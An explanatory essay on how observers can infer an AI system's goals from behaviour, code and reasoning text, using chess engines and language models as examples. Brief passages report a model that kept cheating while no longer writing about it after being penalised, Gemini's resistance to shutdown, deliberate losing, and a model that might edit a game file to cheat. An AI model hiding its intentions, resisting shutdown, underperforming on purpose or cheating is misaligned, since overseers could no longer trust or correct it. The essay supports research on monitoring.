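Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and tries to recover the reward, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal, but even then many different rewards can fit it. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no other behaviour could have earned more.

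Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They describe an agent as a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer knows the complete behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that produces it:

```
p(R) = π
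```

Any reward is compatible with the policy π if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behavior unchanged. If the planner −p treats any reward as p would treat its negative, then −p with the reward −R behaves exactly like p with R.

The small search tree from the start of the report shows this in chess. The engine picks the move with the better worst case. A second program reverses every score, so the positions that are worst for White get the highest scores. It also reverses the search rule, finding the highest score each move can lead to and picking the move where that score is lowest.

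| White's move | Engine's scores | Lowest | Second program's scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +300, −100 | −100 | −300, +100 | +100 |
| B | +40, +20 | **+20** | −40, −20 | **−20** |

Both programs play B, and they would choose the same move in every other position too. An observer could say that the first wants to win and searches well, and the second wants to lose and searches as badly as possible.

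When two explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that it does not help identify the right one. Reversing both signs adds very little length. Some of the shortest explanations are also absurd, such as an agent that wants nothing and behaves as it does anyway, or one whose only wish is to do whatever it does. They conjecture that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it has to include that person's particular biases. For example, it might have to record why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The other results require a reasonable programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one.

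Watching for longer would not help, because the observer in this argument already knows all of the agent's behaviour. The observer needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about what someone else wants.

A reader who has an engine's code knows more than its behaviour shows, because the code separates the terminal scores from the search. If a losing engine scores a win above a loss and looks for high scores, but stops after one ply, it is trying to win and searching too shallowly. If it scores a loss above a win, looks for high scores and searches deeply, it is trying to lose. The doubly reversed program scores a loss above a win but looks for low scores, so the reversals cancel out and a reader would treat it as an ordinary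 engine in odd notation. This reading also requires the mild assumption that a program's objective is whatever it chooses moves to increase.

The reader can also test an engine's goal by letting it search deeper. If the goal is to win, the engine should lose less often, and if the goal is to lose, it should lose sooner. A language model has no separate part that contains only its skill, as the engine's search does, but letting the model write more before answering may be a similar test.

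Suppose a language model keeps losing, and before one of its mistakes it writes, "I want to win, so I'll take the bishop." A weak player that wanted to win might well write this, but so might a model that was losing on purpose, if training had taught it to sound like a chess player. The sentence is evidence that the model is a weak player that wants to win, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often each kind of model would write it.

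### How much a stated aim is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have some goal G, such as losing on purpose. In a test, 60% of the models with this goal write text that suggests it, and so do 2% of the models without it.

| | Models with G | Models without G | Share that have G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing text | 60 | 18 | 60 / 78 = 77% |
| No revealing text | 40 | 882 | 40 / 922 = 4.3% |

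Before the test, an observer should give each of these models a 10% chance of having the goal. That chance rises to 77% if the model writes text that suggests the goal, and falls to 4.3% if it doesn't.

If the models become harder to monitor, the 60% might fall to 20%.

| | Models with G | Models without G | Share that have G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing text | 20 | 18 | 20 / 38 = 53% |
| No revealing text | 80 | 882 | 80 / 962 = 8.3% |

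An admission is still strong evidence, since it makes the goal about five times as likely as before. But the observer now learns almost nothing from silence, which only lowers the probability from 10% to 8.3%.

An admission is weaker evidence of a goal when models without the goal also write admissions, perhaps because they are playing a role or because their reasoning covers what a test might be for. If they did so 10% of the time instead of 2%, the first table would have 90 false admissions and 60 true ones, and the share of admissions that are true would drop from 77% to 40%.

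Whether more transcripts help depends on how consistently each model behaves across them. If a model with the goal had an independent 60% chance of revealing it in each transcript, ten transcripts that didn't reveal it would reduce the probability that the model has the goal to about 1 in 70,000. But the 60% could also mean that 60 of the 100 models reveal the goal every time and the other 40 never do. If the models without the goal are equally consistent, ten such transcripts leave the probability at 4.3%, the same as one. Nobody can measure these rates directly for a goal that nobody has found yet. Experiments that plant a goal in a model are probably the best way to estimate them, though a planted goal may show up in the text more or less often than one that arose by accident.

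For a classical engine, the corresponding rates are close to 100% and 0%. If its search ranks a win above everything else, a line of code makes it do so, and a careful reader will find that line. Most of the remaining doubt is about bugs or whether the program running is the one the reader saw. G must also be a lasting goal in this calculation, but a single transcript from a language model often shows only an immediate intention.

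### The intentional stance

Anyone who has played chess against a computer has inferred its goals without reading code or reasoning text. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer traces electrical energy through the circuits, which would work in principle but is useful mainly when something has broken. From the design stance, the observer follows the program and assumes that it works as designed. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their programmers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the observer assumes that the computer is rational, works out its goals and information, and predicts the most reasonable move.

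This rarely picks out a single move, but Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that usually perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. If the predictions are accurate, the observer has some reason to think they attributed the right goals. For Dennett, as his dispute with Fodor showed, having beliefs and desires just is being reliably predictable in this way.

Dennett answers the objection that, on this view, anything could have desires. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that nobody learns anything from this description, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to match. The same answer works against the agent whose only wish is to do whatever it does, because an observer who has seen part of its behaviour cannot use that wish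 to predict the rest.

Comparing predictions cannot rule out the reversed pair, which makes the same predictions as the original. Dennett rules such cases out at the start. He attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs and situation, and requires a special explanation for any that are bizarre or harmful to it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these are normative assumptions. Dennett justifies them on the grounds that natural selection or an engineer has made the system good at getting what it needs. This argument is sound for Stockfish, whose developers test each change by whether it wins games. It is weaker for a language model, because training makes the model good at earning reward, and two different aims can earn the same reward, as with the CoinRun agent.

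Dennett also discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to them, so beliefs and desires may exist only for observers who can't do the physics. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they would not understand what had happened unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Likewise, someone who followed every comparison in a chess engine's search would know its next move, but might never notice that the engine would have reached checkmate another way if this one had been blocked.

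An observer who finds a goal this way has not necessarily found anything inside the machine. Dennett distinguishes the claim that people's behaviour follows a pattern of beliefs and desires from the claim that their brains contain a matching set of parts. He thinks the first is beyond doubt, and he expects some version of the second to prove correct but regards it as unproven. A language model might therefore have a goal in the full sense even if no researcher could find where its weights store it.

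The intentional stance works badly when a system has design flaws. A rational player does not give up a rook to postpone the loss of a bishop, so an observer who assumed rationality would not foresee the horizon effect. Dennett accepts that nobody can predict such lapses from the stance, but a reader who knew the formula and the search depth could.

### The case for the written objective

One answer to the question of which kind of visibility matters more relies on how much ground a written objective covers.

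1. A goal concerns circumstances that nobody has observed yet, so good evidence about it should apply to those circumstances too.
2. When a program chooses by comparing scores, the rule behind the scores applies to every situation the program can meet, and a reader can examine the rule before the program has done anything.
3. A passage of reasoning text comes from one episode.
4. A written objective therefore says more about a system's goals than reasoning text does.

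The second premise is true of a classical engine, but a reader who knows the rule can still miss things the engine reliably does. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) discusses Dennett's chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" and considers how it might behave this way without ever representing that aim.

The program might contain an instruction to bring out the queen early, which anyone reading the code would find at once. Cummins, like Fodor, still denies that the program believes it should bring out the queen early, because it only carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

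The habit might also come from the order of the program's steps. Suppose the program checks moves by its least valuable pieces first, and turns to the queen only if none of these scores well enough. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to find in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. A reader could work this out, but only by considering the move order and the scoring together.

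In Cummins's third case, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents all exploit them in much the same way, until only the queen can protect the program's knights. So the cause of the queen's move lies partly outside the code, and Cummins remarks that bringing out the queen is really the opponent's goal. He compares the program to directions to his house: two lefts, a right and a stop opposite the blue Chevy. The directions don't contain his address, and they may lead to the wrong place if someone moves the car.

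A defender of the written objective can reply that habits like these are not goals, because they depend on particular opponents and positions. The terminal scores show what the engine aims for against every opponent. This is a good answer to a question about goals, but it helps less with predicting behaviour.

The argument works less well for language models, because its second premise is false for them. Their training objective does not determine what they aim for in new situations, which are what the first premise is about. The argument is sound for classical engines, but for other systems it mostly gives developers a reason to wish those systems had a written objective too.

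### The case for readable reasoning

The opposite answer starts from the systems that people now worry about.

1. Most questions about machines' goals now concern learned systems, and these contain no written goal to consult.
2. Behaviour alone fits too many goals.
3. Reasoning text often states an aim in words, and it can be part of the computation that leads to the action.
4. Reasoning text is therefore the best evidence available.

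Dennett makes a similar point about people. He asks how anyone could attribute to a person who had not put it into words a desire as specific as one for a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He calls a person's "unextorted word" the best evidence of what they want.

Two of his warnings seem to apply to language models, though he was not writing about them. The first is that language can make a desire look more precise than it is. If a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many, any number the customer gives will be more exact than what they wanted. The second is that once people have declared a desire, they have an interest in satisfying exactly what they declared. A reasoning model reads its own text, so an aim might start to guide it because it wrote that aim down. The text would then be accurate for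 that run, but a second run might produce a different sentence and a different aim.

Reasoning text is much weaker evidence of a model's goals when training penalises the model for revealing them. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it stopped writing this but continued to cheat.

Even without such pressure, calling reasoning text "the best evidence available" is too strong. The teams that uncovered a planted objective got little help from the model's own account. Google DeepMind's researchers learned most about Gemini's resistance to shutdown by changing its instructions, though they knew which instructions to change because they had read its reasoning. Reasoning text is therefore an excellent source of hypotheses about a learned system's goals, but only sometimes a good test of them.

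### The case for control

Both arguments assume that an observer can tell in advance which kind of material to trust. A third argument rejects this.

1. A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards across changed circumstances.
2. A formula or sentence is informative about a goal only if it helps to control the system's actions, so that changing it would change them in the way its meaning suggests.
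3. Some code does not control actions in this way, and neither does some reasoning text.
4. An observer should therefore find out what controls the actions, and read that.

Dennett and Cummins hold views close to this, although they were writing about mental representation, not machine inspection. Dennett argues that an internal feature can represent something only through its role in regulating behaviour. Cummins separates the rules a system represents, and can reason about, from the instructions it executes. Only the instructions turn what the system knows into behaviour, and a system may know a rule without being able to follow it.

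The last part of the second premise is necessary because something can control a machine's behavior while revealing little about its goals. The scrambled openings helped the small mathematics models answer correctly, but nobody could have learned the models' goals from them. When an engine uses a random number to choose between two equally good moves, that number controls the choice but has nothing to do with the engine's goal.

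But something can be good evidence of a cause without having any effects of its own, so the premise is wrong to say "only if". A thermometer reading shows that a patient has a fever but doesn't cause it. If the same process in a network leads both to cheating and to a sentence about cheating, the sentence is evidence of the cheating, even if deleting it would not change what the model does. METR's monitor detected the use of trivial clues largely from what was missing in the text.

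The argument can still hold if it requires a dependable connection between what the observer reads and what the system does. That connection is probably most durable when the text controls the behaviour. Training can remove a sentence that is merely a by-product and leave the behaviour intact, as happened in OpenAI's experiment. But if the model needs the sentence to produce the behaviour, removing the sentence also removes the behaviour, unless the model finds another way to produce it.

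Control is also hard to establish in a language model. It requires tests that edit the text, like the one proposed for chess explanations, and outsiders usually can't run them on a model that its developer keeps private. In an engine, a reader can trace the path from the terminal score to the move. Someone who accepts the case for control will therefore find that code meets the requirement more often than reasoning text does, because the connection is easier to check.

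### An engine with a false comment

Programmers put comments in their code for other people, and the computer ignores them. Suppose that a chess engine contains these two lines:

```
# Winning the game is worth more than anything else.
WIN_SCORE = -200
```

In the position with the free bishop and the back-rank mate, an engine that searched one ply would score the bishop capture at +6.2 and checkmate at −200, so it would take the bishop. It would refuse checkmate whenever it had any other move. An observer who saw only its games would see it keep winning material without giving checkmate, and might well conclude that it wanted to win but was bad at endgames.

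The comment is the most readable statement of purpose in the program, and it is false. Supporters of readable reasoning could fairly say that they never meant their argument for systems whose code can be read. Supporters of the written objective get the right answer if they count only the lines the computer executes. But the comment is written too, so their reason for ignoring it has to be that it doesn't control anything. A reader can confirm this by deleting the comment, which doesn't affect how the engine plays, and then changing −200 to 200, which makes it give checkmate.

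Names inside the executable code can mislead in the same way. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers who label part of a program "GOAL" are assuming what they ought to show (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He recommended giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, to see whether anyone would still be convinced that it did what the old name implied. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, extends the test to every suggestive English name in a program.

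A chess engine does well on McDermott's test. With the comment gone and WIN_SCORE renamed G0034, a reader can still see that the program returns this number when the opponent is in check and has no legal move, and that the search selects higher numbers. A thermostat does badly because, as Dennett points out, its unlabeled internal states could just as well concern the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what it is connected to. An interpretation of a chess engine has to fit many more details, including 64 squares and the movements of six kinds of piece, so few other interpretations are possible. The numbers in a language model's weights have no names to begin with, and any labels researchers give them have to pass the same test.

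### A utility function in the prompt

A company could try to give a language model a written objective by putting one in its instructions. A utility function is a formula that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Suppose the prompt of a customer-service model includes this one and tells the model to maximise it:

```
utility = 10 × (requests closed) − 50 × (complaints)
```

The model scores 80 − 50 = 30 if it rushes through eight requests and causes one complaint, and 40 if it handles four carefully and causes none, so the careful option scores higher. If the company changes the penalty for a complaint from 50 to 5, rushing scores 75 and becomes the higher-scoring option.

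A chess engine's program applies its formula to positions and compares the results. No part of a language model's program does this with a formula in the prompt, which the network only processes as more text. In Cummins's terms, the model may represent the function without executing it. The formula in the prompt is as exact as Shannon's, and someone used to reading engines might mistake it for the model's objective.

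An observer can see from the reasoning text whether the model works out the two totals, but the model could still write them down correctly and then choose the other option. To find out whether the function controls the choice, researchers could run the model with both versions of the function and see whether it switches from careful work to rushing. They could then reverse the function's sign so that it rewards complaints. If the model still tried to please customers, it would be following something it had learned in training.

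A model that passed every such test would maximise whatever function the company put in its prompt. If the company changed the function, the model would still follow the prompt. That habit is a better candidate for the model's goal than any of the functions. Even a formula that fully controlled the model's choices would show only what the model was trying to do under that prompt.

### A language model that calls a chess engine

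Many language models can use other programs as tools, so a single system can have both kinds of visibility. Suppose a model plays chess by sending each position to an engine, which returns the legal moves ranked from best to worst. The model then chooses a move and explains it in words.

When a parent asks the model to let a six-year-old win, it starts playing the engine's lowest-ranked moves. The engine's code has not changed, and its terminal scores still rank winning highest, but the system as a whole now works skilfully towards losing. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal, since the model uses the engine's calculation of how to win in order to do the opposite. Someone who inferred the system's goal from the engine's complete source code would identify the engine's objective correctly but wrongly conclude that the system was trying to win.

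An observer would learn more from a sentence such as "the child should win, so I'll choose a weak move" than from all of that code. To check whether the sentence explains the model's choice, researchers could secretly swap the best and worst moves in the engine's list. If the model still picks from the bottom, and so plays the strongest move, it is choosing by position in the list, and any chess reasons it gives are probably justifications added afterwards. Researchers could then withdraw the parent's request. If the model goes back to picking from the top of the list, it was losing because of the request, not because it has a goal of losing that carries over from game to game.

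The engine's code also no longer guarantees what the system will not do. The engine can consider only legal moves, but the language model may be able to do other things, such as editing the file that stores the position. To find out whether the system would cheat, a reader would have to study the language model by reading its reasoning text and running experiments that change its circumstances.
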